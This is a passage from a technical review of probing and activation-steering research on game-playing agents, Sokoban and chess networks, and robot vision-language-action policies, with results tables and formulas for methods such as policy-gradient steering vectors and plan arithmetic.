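This is a steering vector with identical entries and coefficient c. With no offset in layer 4a, the agent chose the blue key 93 percent of the time. An offset of +4.8 made it choose the green key 94 percent of the time, and an offset of −5.8 made it choose the red key 52 percent. The agent could still navigate, but at extreme offsets it more often collected nothing. Contrastive steering towards or away from an object, as in the maze experiments, was much less effective.

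This vector can also steer the agent to other objects, so it is not a "green key" direction. In layer 2a, an offset of only +0.30 sent the agent to the red key 75 percent of the time, and +0.40 sent it to the gem 12 percent of the time. Steering towards the gem worked best in the first layer, where it succeeded 50 percent of the time. The author found these values by trying many offsets and concedes that it is hard to predict which object a given offset will steer the agent towards.

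### Marking places to visit

The author's explanation is spatial gating. In layer 4a, strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object rise to nearly zero. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding a positive number to every activation therefore makes the game look further along, as if the agent already had the blue key, so it goes for the green key, the next target in the usual order. Spatial gating does not explain why a negative offset leads to the red key. The author suggests that extreme values may somehow wrap around to a later target.

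In a more direct test, the author set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, which should make those arms look finished. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, even though the walls and objects hadn't moved. It still avoided the edited arms when the author shuffled the objects. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior, and leaving out one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25 percent.

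Zero is a normal value for these activations, so this edit provides the thesis's best causal evidence, though the evidence concerns places rather than objects. Like the cheese vector, the edit changes how the network responds to one part of the picture. The claim that activation levels identify the objects depends more on the uniform offsets and on another experiment. In that experiment, the author set one cell of one channel to various values and recorded where the agent went. Different values attracted the agent to different objects, but most successful edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The author warns that such edits, like the uniform offsets, may use the learned weights in a way that never occurs in ordinary play. The thesis also covers only one game and one small network, mostly at a single point in training.

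### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that solves 97.3 percent of new levels. The agent has no built-in simulator for trying out moves, but its network has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move. Each of the network's three main layers has 32 channels arranged in an 8-by-8 grid that matches the board.

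Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square. They defined two properties of each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode ended.

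A probe for one square received only the 32 activations at that square's position in a layer. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Each score is an average over the five answers, which keeps "never", by far the most common answer, from dominating.

| What the probe receives | Agent's movement | Box's movement |
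|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| One square of layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square of layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 × 3 squares of layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Activations at one square can easily score higher than the square itself, because they can contain information from the rest of the board, while an empty square looks the same wherever the agent is going. The scores for 3 × 3 squares are a fairer comparison, and the gap is still large. The scores for one square's activations also rose during training, so they do not come from the architecture alone.

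The agent apparently stores what will happen on each square, not a numbered list of moves. If it stored a list such as "left, left, up, right", a probe should be able to read its action several steps ahead. Bush and colleagues gave such probes a whole layer as input and 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but these larger probes did only slightly better than probes that received the board itself.

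When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for five steps before moving, the plans decoded with the probes became more accurate. In levels where an obvious first push would block a corridor, the number of waiting steps the agent needed to solve at least half the levels rose with the corridor's length, from zero for the shortest corridors to three for the longest. A search that extends a route square by square should show this pattern.

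### Changing the Sokoban plan

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for the desired answer, w, to the activations g at a square:

g′ = g + w

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used the weights of untrained probes, scaled to about the same length as the vectors they replaced.

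| Layer edited | Long path, trained probe | Long path, random probe | Long box route, trained probe | Long box route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better on average, so their directions matter. But the random probes varied widely. For the long path in layer 3, the five random probes had a mean success rate of 27.8 percent and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, which is possible only if at least one succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Evidently, even a random vector can steer the agent away from a path if researchers add it to the squares along that path. This fits the researchers' finding that leaving out the edits to the short route made steering less successful, especially when they were changing the agent's own path.

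The edits also changed the plan that the probes read a few steps later. Part of this change is automatic, because adding w to g raises the probe's score for the corresponding answer from w · g to w · g + |w|². But the plan also changed on squares the researchers had not edited, where new arrows traced the rest of the long route. The network had used the edited squares to construct a different plan.

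The same method could improve the agent's play. In a separate set of 200 levels, the agent always failed unless it had time to wait, because it immediately pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor. Adding vectors for the correct moves let it solve levels without waiting. As with other steering vectors, the coefficient could not be too small or too large.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that DeepMind trained entirely on games against itself. Its network estimates who will win and which moves are promising, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether the network had developed concepts that human players use.

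They expressed each concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation adds up scores for features such as king safety and threats. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including one for whether a player has both bishops. Each layer has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, so an unrestricted probe could fit accidental patterns. They therefore penalised the size of the weights. For a concept with value c and activations z, the probe minimises

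average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

where b is a constant and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes most weights to zero, so that the probe uses only a small part of the layer.

The researchers scored each probe by r², the share of a concept's variation across new positions that the probe explains. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Probes for many concepts began to improve around 32,000 steps. As controls, they trained some probes on the network's input and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

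The opponent's checkmate threats became easier to read from layer to layer, so the network must look at least one move ahead without help from the search. Differences in the number of pieces were easiest to read in early layers and much harder to read in later ones. Later layers may discard this information after using it or store it in a form that a linear probe can't extract. Several pawn concepts were hard to read in every layer, though the penalty may have been partly responsible, since pawns are spread over many squares.

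McGrath and colleagues examined the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated White's chances relative to Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search follows exchanges of pieces to the end, so its evaluation of a single position doesn't have to account for them, but AlphaZero's network does.

### Concepts without human names

All these probes depend on concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that chess players might not know. Their method compares the line of play AlphaZero's search prefers with a worse alternative, and finds a vector along which the activations for the better line score higher. They kept a vector only if its concept seemed new compared with human play and they could teach it to another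 network through example positions.

They then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters. The players first solved positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and finally solved new ones. All four improved, which suggests that the positions selected using the vectors had something in common that very strong players could learn from. But the sample was small, and getting used to AlphaZero's style could have helped the players whatever the concept was.

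The lessons also don't test whether the network uses the vector to choose moves. The players learned from positions and moves, and a vector can help researchers select instructive positions even if the network never uses it. Schut and colleagues had a separate intervention for testing this, concept amplification, which adds the vector to the network's activations.

### Why reading does not guarantee steering

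Chess probes can also detect properties that merely correlate with the intended one, so McGrath and colleagues made no causal claims about theirs. If a network represented only whether an enemy piece attacks the queen, a probe for "the queen can be captured" would still score well, because the two nearly always coincide.

Changing the position on the board doesn't always isolate one concept, because chess concepts depend on each other. For example, moving a threatened queen to safety puts the king in check if the queen was shielding it. Researchers can edit the network's activations instead, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may produce combinations the network has never encountered and make its later computations incoherent. The extreme values in the Heist experiments carry the same risk.

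*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses an edit that reduces this risk in a language model. Given one prompt about someone born in the 1920s and another about someone born in the 1980s, the edit replaces the first prompt's activation along a candidate direction with the second's, so the size of the change is one that occurs naturally. If the model uses the direction to represent birth year, its answer should move to the 1980s. Probes trained without a penalty on their weights tended to rely on directions that failed such tests. McGrath and colleagues' penalty may therefore also have helped them avoid such directions, although a penalty can't rule out every accompanying property.

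The clearest failure of vector arithmetic in a game-playing policy comes from Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* reports that probes trained on the agent's activations predicted its goals accurately, but so did probes trained on the raw observations, because an agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what it should do next. Adding the activation probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

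The author also redirected the agent by training copies of it on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transferring the most useful weight changes to the original. Changing between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough to match the retrained copies. The author suspects that the agent has separate reflexes for particular goals, rather than a single representation of its current goal that a researcher could replace.

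The comparison with raw observations would have distinguished Sokoban, where steering worked, from Craftax, where it failed. But it doesn't identify the best layer to edit. In Sokoban, box movements were easiest to read from layer 2, but edits to layer 3 changed the box's route more often. In the levels with the blocked corridor, box edits to layer 2 worked no better than random ones, although edits to the agent's path worked very well there.

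Bush and colleagues found larger mismatches between probe accuracy and the success of edits in other Sokoban networks. In one with nine layers, probes read box movements slightly better in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits to layer 6 were much more successful. The researchers suggest that several layers contain the plan for the boxes, but only layer 6 changes it. In a network without memory, edits worked very well in the first layer, even though probes were more accurate in later ones. An early plan may be rough and therefore hard to read, but later layers can still build on a change to it.

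How researchers turn a probe into a steering vector also matters. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights directly, and in both of these other networks they had to multiply them by four. For a robot policy, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) derives the steering direction by passing the probe's direction back through the part of the network that produces the actions, and the resulting vectors steered the robot.

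## Steering methods compared in games

Contrastive steering redirected the mouse in the maze but had much less effect on the agent in Heist. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, tested contrastive steering in a game simple enough to show one reason it fails. They also proposed finding vectors from reward instead of examples, and checked whether several such vectors can be added together. Other researchers have trained policies from the start so that their vectors can be added.

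### Two routes to one goal

The game is a three-by-three grid with a blocked centre. The agent starts in the middle of the left side and has to reach the middle of the right side. It can go along the top or the bottom, and both routes take four moves. Poupart and colleagues trained a small network without memory to reach the goal, and introduced a preference between the routes afterwards. The unsteered agent took the top route with probability 0.43 and the bottom route with probability 0.57.

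The researchers recorded 20 runs of this policy and used them to fit several kinds of steering. Contrastive steering compared successful runs by the top route with those by the bottom route. The method from *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), designed for robots, uses a matrix to favour activation patterns typical of one group but not the other. K-Steer trains a classifier to tell the groups apart and shifts the activations in the direction that changes its classification. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. The table shows how often the agent took the desired route when the researchers steered it towards the top and towards the bottom.

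| Method | Top route, steering to the top | Bottom route, steering to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive steering | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Policy-gradient vector | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Contrastive steering made the desired route slightly less likely in both directions, though the differences were no larger than the variation between repetitions. COAST's results were close to chance both times. Only fine-tuning and the new policy-gradient vector clearly worked. Similarly, fitted vectors outperformed mean differences in Meral and colleagues' image generators.

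The comparison slightly favours the policy-gradient vector because it changed both hidden layers, while the other activation methods changed only the last one. But a policy-gradient vector restricted to the last layer still reached 0.81 in a separate test. Noisy data can't explain the gap either. When the researchers used just one successful run per route, contrastive steering gave 0.40 for the top route and 0.55 for the bottom, while the policy-gradient vector again gave 0.82 and 0.83.

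### The same observation before both choices

In a network without memory, the current observation determines the activations. Both routes begin on the same square, so the activations there are the same whichever route the agent then takes. Subtracting one route's activations from the other's therefore gives zero at the fork, the only point where the agent chooses between them.

The vector that the researchers used was not zero, because they averaged over all the steps of each run. With one four-step run per route, the start square cancels and leaves

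v = ¼ [(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) − (h₄ + h₅ + h₆)]

where h₁ to h₃ are the activations on the three squares of the top row and h₄ to h₆ those on the bottom row. This vector describes being in the top row rather than the bottom row. It records where the agent went, not why it went there. Adding it on the start square should make the activations a little more like those in the top row, where the policy normally moves right, or down from the last square. Neither move takes the agent up from the start.

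A vector like this could probably distinguish the two groups of runs very well after the first move, so this is another readable property that is useless for control. Contrastive steering could still work, because a vector that describes the top row might happen to push the agent upwards. The argument also assumes that the agent's choice does not depend on anything the network can observe. If an agent took different routes because the layouts differed, the activations at the fork would differ too, and the contrast might capture part of the reason.

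The cheese vector avoids the problem because it contrasts two observations rather than two choices. The activations with and without the cheese differ before the network chooses an action, and the same is true of the two mazes used to compute the top-right vector. This approach requires something that a researcher can add to the observation or remove from it, so it doesn't work for a preference between two equally good routes in an unchanging grid.

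### A vector from reward

The policy-gradient vector compares the actions themselves, weighted by how well they turned out:

v = E[(G − b) ∇h log π(a | o)]

Here o is an observation, a is the action the agent took and π(a | o) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The gradient ∇h log π(a | o) is the direction in which to change the activations h to make that action more likely. G is the return, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. In the gridworld, a run earned +1 for reaching the goal by the top route and −1 for reaching it by the bottom route. The baseline b is a typical return, such as the average over the recorded runs, and E means the average over all the recorded steps.

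Each action contributes the direction that makes it more likely if its return was above average, and the opposite direction if its return was below average. Reinforcement learning has long used the same formula to adjust weights. Poupart and colleagues apply it to activations and average the results into one fixed vector. They also multiply each term by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action when the runs come from a different policy, but this corrects only part of the mismatch.

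A small example, with numbers chosen here for illustration, shows how this avoids the zero. Suppose that the agent can only go up or down at the fork, and that h consists of two numbers, a score for up and a score for down. The network converts the scores into probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57 by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The slopes are then

∇h log π(up) = (0.57, −0.57) and ∇h log π(down) = (−0.43, 0.43)

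With one run per route, the returns are 1 and −1 and the baseline is 0, so

v = ½ [1 × (0.57, −0.57) − 1 × (−0.43, 0.43)] = (0.5, −0.5)

Both runs have the same activations at the fork but different slopes. Adding 2v raises the score for up by 1 and lowers the score for down by 1, which increases the probability of going up from 0.43 to 0.85. Subtracting 2v instead reduces it to 0.09.

### Limiting the change

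The formula gives a direction but not a safe coefficient. Poupart and colleagues limit how far steering may change the policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities π and the steered ones π′:

KL = Σ π(a | o) log [π(a | o) / π′(a | o)]

It is 0 if the two are identical. For small changes, it is approximately ½α² vᵀFv, where α is the coefficient and F, the Fisher matrix, is the average of ∇h log π multiplied by its own transpose. The number vᵀFv measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to a step along v. Setting the approximation equal to a limit ε gives

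α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

In the example, vᵀFv is 0.43 × 0.57² + 0.57 × 0.43², or about 0.245. A limit of 0.1 gives a coefficient of 0.90 and raises the probability of going up to 0.65. The limit applies to the average over many observations, so it permits a larger change at the fork if the policy barely changes elsewhere. With a limit of 0.1 in the real gridworld, the agent took the top route with a probability of 0.80. (For the comparison of methods in the table above, the researchers instead chose each coefficient by trying several values on separate runs.)

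The formula is reliable only for small changes, and the choice of layer still matters. Using more recorded runs did not steadily help either. With 4 to 64 runs, the probability of the top route varied between 0.71 and 0.86 without a clear trend.

### A direction without a known meaning

The result is a linear direction in the same sense as a smile direction, because adding one fixed vector changes the output predictably. Unlike the two maze vectors, it works both when added and when subtracted. But nobody started from a concept such as "top route" and looked for its representation. Poupart and colleagues state that a change in behaviour does not establish what a vector means.

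The action probabilities on each square suggest that the vector simply makes the agent more likely to move up, rather than making it prefer the top route. With vectors fitted to one run per route, the average probability of moving up from the start rose from 0.42 to 0.73. In the top-right corner, where the agent has to move down to reach the goal, the probability of moving up also rose, from 0.05 to 0.19, while that of moving down fell from 0.93 to 0.75. This lengthened the average path only slightly, from 4.36 to 4.51 steps.

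### Forks, pins and skewers

Poupart and colleagues tested whether these vectors can be added together in Maia-1500, a chess network trained to predict the moves of human players rated 1500. They fitted separate vectors for three tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. In a skewer, the more valuable piece is in front and has to move, exposing the one behind.

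Each vector came from 40 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other, and had its own KL limit of 0.1. The researchers then added all three vectors without reducing their coefficients and measured how much this raised the network's log-probability of the correct move in new puzzles. The table compares the result with fine-tuning, LoRA and ReFT. LoRA restricts the weight changes to a small number of parameters, and ReFT learns a small correction that depends on the current activations.

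| Method | Numbers stored for all three tactics | Gain, one at a time | Gain, all three together | KL, all three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 9,288 | 0.378 | 0.761 | 0.661 |
| LoRA | 46,080 | 0.378 | 0.803 | 0.658 |
| Fine-tuning | 663,552 | 0.382 | 0.807 | 0.670 |
| Policy-gradient vectors | 1,152 | 0.403 | 0.804 | 0.689 |

A gain of 0.403 means the correct move became about 1.5 times as likely, and a gain of 0.804 means 2.2 times. The vectors did not interfere with each other, as every tactic gained at least 1.5 times as much from the combination as from its own vector alone. The results were similar for Maia networks trained on games by weaker and stronger players, although the ranking of the methods changed.

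This is good evidence that the vectors can be combined, but weaker evidence that each tactic has its own direction. If each vector affected only its own tactic, adding the pin and skewer vectors would leave the gain on forks unchanged, but that gain roughly doubled. Under the approximation behind the limit, the total KL divergence would be about 0.3 for three unrelated vectors and about 0.9 for three identical ones. The measured total was 0.689, so the vectors probably overlap a great deal. They may share a component that favours puzzle solutions in general over the moves an average player would make, in which case adding them is partly like raising the coefficient of a single vector. Testing the fork vector alone on pins and skewers would help to settle this.

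Adding vectors also didn't work everywhere in the network. In the part that produces the final move probabilities, the vectors had an average gain of 0.093 when used separately, but using all three together made the correct moves less likely (−0.082). The successful vectors used one number per channel, applied to the whole board. When the researchers fitted a separate number for every square, the average gain for single tactics fell from 0.403 to 0.208, perhaps because 40 puzzles are too few to fit so many numbers.

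A higher probability for the correct move in a puzzle is not the same as stronger play, as Poupart and colleagues point out.

### More passes in football

Poupart and colleagues ran their last test in Google Research Football, a simulated team game. One existing team policy, called group_pressure, won the ball often but completed only 6.0 passes per match on average. They rewarded completed passes and fitted a vector to recordings of the team playing itself. Adding the vector raised the average to 29.8.

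| Method | Passes attempted | Passes completed | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Random vector | 17.8 | 5.6 | −0.2 |
| ReFT | 26.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| LoRA | 56.4 | 32.0 | −0.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Policy-gradient vector | 64.0 | 29.8 | −0.4 |

With the vector, the team attempted more passes but still completed about 47 percent of them. The standard deviation between matches was 16.0 completed passes, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) did not improve. Vectors fitted to matches against one opponent also increased passing against the others.

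Other combinations of team and goal were much less successful. The researchers fitted vectors for passing, winning back the ball and shooting for each of four teams, using that team's own matches. Averaged over five matches, the intended behaviour increased in only five of the 12 cases. For a team called flank_pass, the passing vector reduced completed passes from 70.2 to 28.2. Vectors fitted to the matches of the team best at each behaviour were no more reliable.

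It is difficult to decide which of many earlier actions deserve credit for a pass. When Poupart and colleagues counted all later rewards equally, the vector for group_pressure gave 7.2 completed passes, about the same as no steering in that test (7.4). When each step of delay reduced a reward to a quarter of its value, the same method gave 29.8. The formula solves the problem of identical activations at a fork, but it still needs a return that reflects what the action caused.

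### Training a policy to respect analogies

All of these vectors come from policies that were not trained to support arithmetic. *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) instead made the parallelogram rule part of training. Its agent moved around a three-dimensional Minecraft world and received tasks such as "visit the pig" or "pick up the cat". The network turned each task into an embedding φ, which influenced how it processed the picture.

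The agent practised only some combinations of action and object. To prepare it for the rest, Oh and colleagues added a training objective that penalises unequal offsets in analogies such as

φ(visit, X) − φ(visit, Y) ≈ φ(pick up, X) − φ(pick up, Y)

If the agent has practised three of these tasks, the equation determines where the embedding of the fourth should be. Giving every task the same embedding would also satisfy the equation, so two further terms keep the embeddings of different tasks apart and make offsets differ when the analogy is false.

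The network multiplied a vector for the action by a vector for the object, entry by entry, so the offset between two actions could depend on the object. Adding the two vectors instead would have made that offset the same for every object.

The table shows how often the agent completed tasks it had never practised. On practised tasks, it succeeded at least 97.5 percent of the time with or without the analogy objective.

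| What was new | Without the analogy objective | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of action and object | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| Object whose type determines what to do | 2.2% | 99.7% |
| Number of repetitions | 24.9% | 94.5% |

In the test with object types, "interact with" meant picking up some objects and turning others into ice. The agent had no information about a new object's type, so it could not have guessed which rule applied. Oh and colleagues supplied this information through the analogies, which linked only objects of the same type. The jump from 2.2 to 99.7 percent therefore shows that the embedding can carry such information to the policy, not that the agent discovered it.

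The agent was trained to perform a task one, three or five times, then tested on two, four, six and seven repetitions. In the analogies, numbers were equally spaced, so the step from two to five had to equal the step from three to six, even when the actions and objects differed.

These results address a different question from the maze experiments. They show that reinforcement learning can produce a policy that uses equal offsets well when researchers add an objective that imposes them on its instructions. They don't show that equal offsets arise without that objective, or that they exist in the activations that respond to the game itself.

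### Plans as sums of steps

In *Plan Arithmetic*, Devin, Geng and colleagues (2019) tried to add and subtract whole tasks the way king − man + woman adds and subtracts words. They trained a network to represent a demonstration as a compositional plan vector, which should equal the sum of the vectors for its steps. If v stands for "take the red cube out of the box and put the yellow one in" and u stands for "take the red cube out", then v − u should stand for "put the yellow cube in".

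They built the subtraction into the policy. A function g turns the first and last observations of a sequence into a vector, and the policy chooses its next action from the current observation and

g(start and end of the demonstration) − g(start and present moment of the agent's own attempt)

This difference should represent what remains to be done. The agent was trained to imitate demonstrated actions, without rewards or labels for the steps in the demonstrations. Training also used an addition loss, which encourages the vectors for two halves of a sequence to add up to the vector for the whole, and a matching loss, which encourages two demonstrations of the same task to have similar vectors.

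One test used a simple crafting game with five skills, such as chopping down a tree or making bread. The agents learned from demonstrations with up to four skills. The researchers then gave them either longer demonstrations or the sum of the vectors for two demonstrations. The entries are percentages of tasks completed.

| Model | 4 skills | 8 skills | 16 skills | Sum, 1 + 1 skills | Sum, 2 + 2 skills | Sum, 4 + 4 skills |
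|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method without subtraction (TECNets) | 49 | 17 | 7 | 59 | 43 | 29 |
| Subtraction only | 51 | 19 | 9 | 31 | 30 | 5 |
| Subtraction and matching loss | 68 | 44 | 31 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtraction and addition loss | 63 | 35 | 27 | 71 | 60 | 26 |
| Subtraction and both losses | 73 | 40 | 28 | 76 | 64 | 30 |

Training never included sums of two demonstrations, but the full model completed 76 percent of the combined tasks when each demonstration showed one skill. When each showed two skills, it completed 64 percent, compared with 73 percent when a single demonstration showed four skills. Both figures fell sharply for longer tasks. On sums of two four-skill demonstrations, the full model did no better on average than TECNets, whose results varied widely.

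The model trained with only the matching loss was the best at following long demonstrations, but it almost never completed tasks specified by a sum of vectors. A policy can therefore handle combined tasks well even when adding its vectors does not work, so success on new tasks is not by itself evidence of vector arithmetic.

In a simulated task with a robot arm and coloured cubes, a model that used only subtraction did nearly as well as the full model. It completed 52 percent of sums of two one-skill tasks, compared with 56 percent for the full model and 22 percent for a version without subtraction. The first two models did about the same when they followed a single demonstration of two skills.

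A plan vector that is exactly a sum cannot specify the order of the steps, because u + v equals v + u. The order has to be determined from the scene, for example when the box must be empty before the yellow cube can go in. Oh and colleagues handled order with a separate network that tracks the current position in a written list. After training on lists of four instructions, their agent completed 75 percent of lists of 20 familiar instructions and 56 percent of lists that included new ones.

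### Later systems

*Generalizing to New Tasks via One-Shot Compositional Subgoals* (2022) builds directly on plan vectors. Its method picks a waypoint in the demonstration based on how far the agent should have progressed, then gives the policy a vector for the next part of the task instead of the whole remaining task.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Additively Compositional Latent Actions for Embodied AI*, apply the addition rule to video. Their network assigns a vector z to the change between two frames, and training encourages

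z(i → k) = z(i → j) + z(j → k)

for any three frames i, j and k from the same short clip. If the rule holds exactly, no change has the vector zero and reversing a movement reverses its sign. The rule suits changes of position better than rotations, because large rotations about different axes give different results in a different order. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded robot clips with large rotations.

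On a set of robot recordings used in training, the squared error in the equation was 0.135 times the average squared length of a vector, compared with 0.386 for the best earlier method. On a set not used in training, the error was 0.089, but the vector for two identical frames, which should have been zero, was 1.3 times as long as the average vector. The vectors were still useful as extra training labels. In a simulated task with unfamiliar pictures as targets, a policy trained with them succeeded 41 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the best earlier method. Wei and colleagues did not add the vectors to command new behaviour, so this result supports the rule only as a training aid.

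Addition can also be exact by construction in a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, trained a controller for a humanoid robot to accept a task vector z and pursue the reward that it represents. For any new reward r, they compute

z = average of r(s) B(s)

over many recorded states s, where B(s) is a vector that the network has learned for each state. The formula is linear, so the vector for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their vectors. This guarantees the arithmetic of the commands but not the resulting behaviour. The robot can only look for the best compromise between the two rewards, and the learned vectors may represent a new reward inaccurately, an error that *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) tries to reduce.

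Order is a problem here too, because a vector computed from a reward is a single command for the whole task and cannot express a sequence of steps, as *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) notes in its work with a controller of this kind. In *Temporal Representation Alignment*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) handled multi-step tasks without explicit addition. They trained a network to give similar representations to each state and the states that follow it, which improved a robot's performance on 13 new combinations of familiar steps by more than 40 percent.

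## Trials on robot policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that controls a robot's movements based on camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate". Developers usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on text and images from the web, and train it further to copy recorded demonstrations. The recordings supply the right action for each moment, much as text supplies the right next word, so most VLAs learn without reward. Trials on VLAs are therefore evidence about trained agents in general, but only indirect evidence about agents trained by reinforcement learning, like the mouse in the maze.

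Two designs appear in most of these trials. OpenVLA and π0-FAST generate each action as a series of tokens, as a language model generates text. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone and a separate action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements. Nearly all the robots are arms that move objects on a table. For models that navigate by following instructions, *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes steering as underexplored.

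### Matching neurons to words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for steering directions in the weights. Each block of a transformer contains a feed-forward layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

output = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The vectors wᵢ, called value vectors, are fixed weights, while the activations fᵢ(x) depend on the input x. Each value vector has as many entries as the final vector that the model converts into a token, so one can calculate which tokens it would favour on its own. For one value vector in π0-FAST, the top ten tokens include "slow", "slowest", "calm" and "calmer". Häon and colleagues found that training on robot data left most of this vocabulary in place and converted less than a quarter of the neurons to predicting actions.

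To steer the robot, they choose a group of value vectors for a word such as "fast" or "up" and set their activations to a fixed number α. This changes the layer's output by

Σ (α − fᵢ(x)) wᵢ, over the chosen group

If α is much larger than the normal activations, the change is close to a fixed steering vector. The method needs no examples of fast or slow movement, but it relies on the assumption that a direction favouring the word "slow" will also make the arm move slowly.

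### Speed and height

In simulation, Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA on ten long household tasks, with ten runs per task. The robot's hand moved 27.7 percent further on average with vectors for "fast" than with vectors for "slow". The effect varied greatly between settings and was slightly reversed in at least one. The comparison includes no unsteered run or random vector, so we can't tell whether "fast" sped the arm up, "slow" held it back, or both.

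For trials on a real arm, Häon and colleagues first trained π0-FAST on two sets of recordings. In 75 recordings, the arm lifted a toy penguin to a low, medium or high position and put it in a basket. In another 120, it put a toy seal on a plate at one of three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. They then activated six value vectors at a time with a coefficient of 10 and compared the results over ten runs with three controls: no steering, six random vectors, and an extra word in the instruction.

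The vectors for "low" produced the lowest paths and those for "slow" produced the smallest movements, while the random vectors had little effect. With the vectors for "high" and "fast", movement was much the same as without steering. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented its normal movement as high and fast.

In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions, and the researchers measured how large the steered movements would have been at each step. The test therefore doesn't show how the arm would behave if it carried out the slowed movements and had to respond to the results. Adding words to the instruction had less effect than steering, but this was a weak control. All the penguin recordings had the same instruction, so the policy couldn't learn from this training what "low place penguin in basket" should change.

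Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found the same asymmetry when they tried value vectors on π0.5. In simulated tasks, the vectors kept the object's lift below 10 centimetres in about 74 percent of runs but never raised it above 20 centimetres. Without steering, fewer than 10 percent of runs met either limit, even when the researchers sampled up to 100 candidate actions at each decision and picked the most suitable. Most normal lifts were therefore evidently between 10 and 20 centimetres, which left room to go higher, so a high baseline can't be the whole explanation for the asymmetry.

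Buurmeijer and colleagues' own method does better by using labelled data. They choose a property in advance and train a linear probe to read it from the activations x as w · x + b. If the reading r is above the permitted maximum m, they add the smallest vector that brings it down to m:

u = (m − r) w / |w|²

Suppose w is (3, 4), the reading is 7 and the maximum is 2. Then u is −5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8), which changes the reading by 3 × (−0.6) + 4 × (−0.8) = −5, bringing it to 2. If the reading is within the limits, the method adds nothing. The direction is fixed, as in ordinary steering, but the coefficient depends on the current activations. A fixed coefficient would shift every reading by the same amount, leaving some outside the limits and pushing others further than necessary.

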